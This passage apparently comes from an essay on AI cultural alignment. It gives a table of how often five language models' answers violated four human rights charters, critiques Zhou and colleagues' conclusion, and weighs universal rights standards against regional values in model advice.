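| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that making models less Western increases the risk of human rights violations, but their results don't establish a general conflict between cultural variety and human rights. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were the least Western, violated each of the four human rights documents more often than GPT-4. But GPT-3.5, the model they describe as the most Western, had the worst result under the South-East Asian charter, and Llama 3 did worse than Qwen under all four documents. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were also the three judges, so they assessed their own answers.

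The most serious objection to common standards is that they may be one region's standards. African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. A model that enforced the declaration everywhere could be imposing Western values while presenting them as neutral.

Later regional charters partly answer this objection. The African charter gives more weight to collective rights, and the South-East Asian and Arab charters give more to state sovereignty and local values, but all of them affirm dignity and equality. Governments wrote these charters, so they may not reflect what most people in each region think, but rights exist partly to protect people from the majority. The 23% of Tajik respondents who said wife-beating was never justified are also part of their culture, and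 a model whose answers matched the average view would contradict them.

Common standards still leave room for argument. Two of the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves and disagreed on 12%. One difficulty was deciding whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is only a personal preference.

Human rights also give little guidance on many everyday questions, such as whether an engineer should put her career before her team's deadline. A developer could therefore use common standards to rule out some advice everywhere, and let users choose among the remaining views. A useful answer to the engineer might explain how each choice would affect her and her colleagues, and how people where she works would probably see it.
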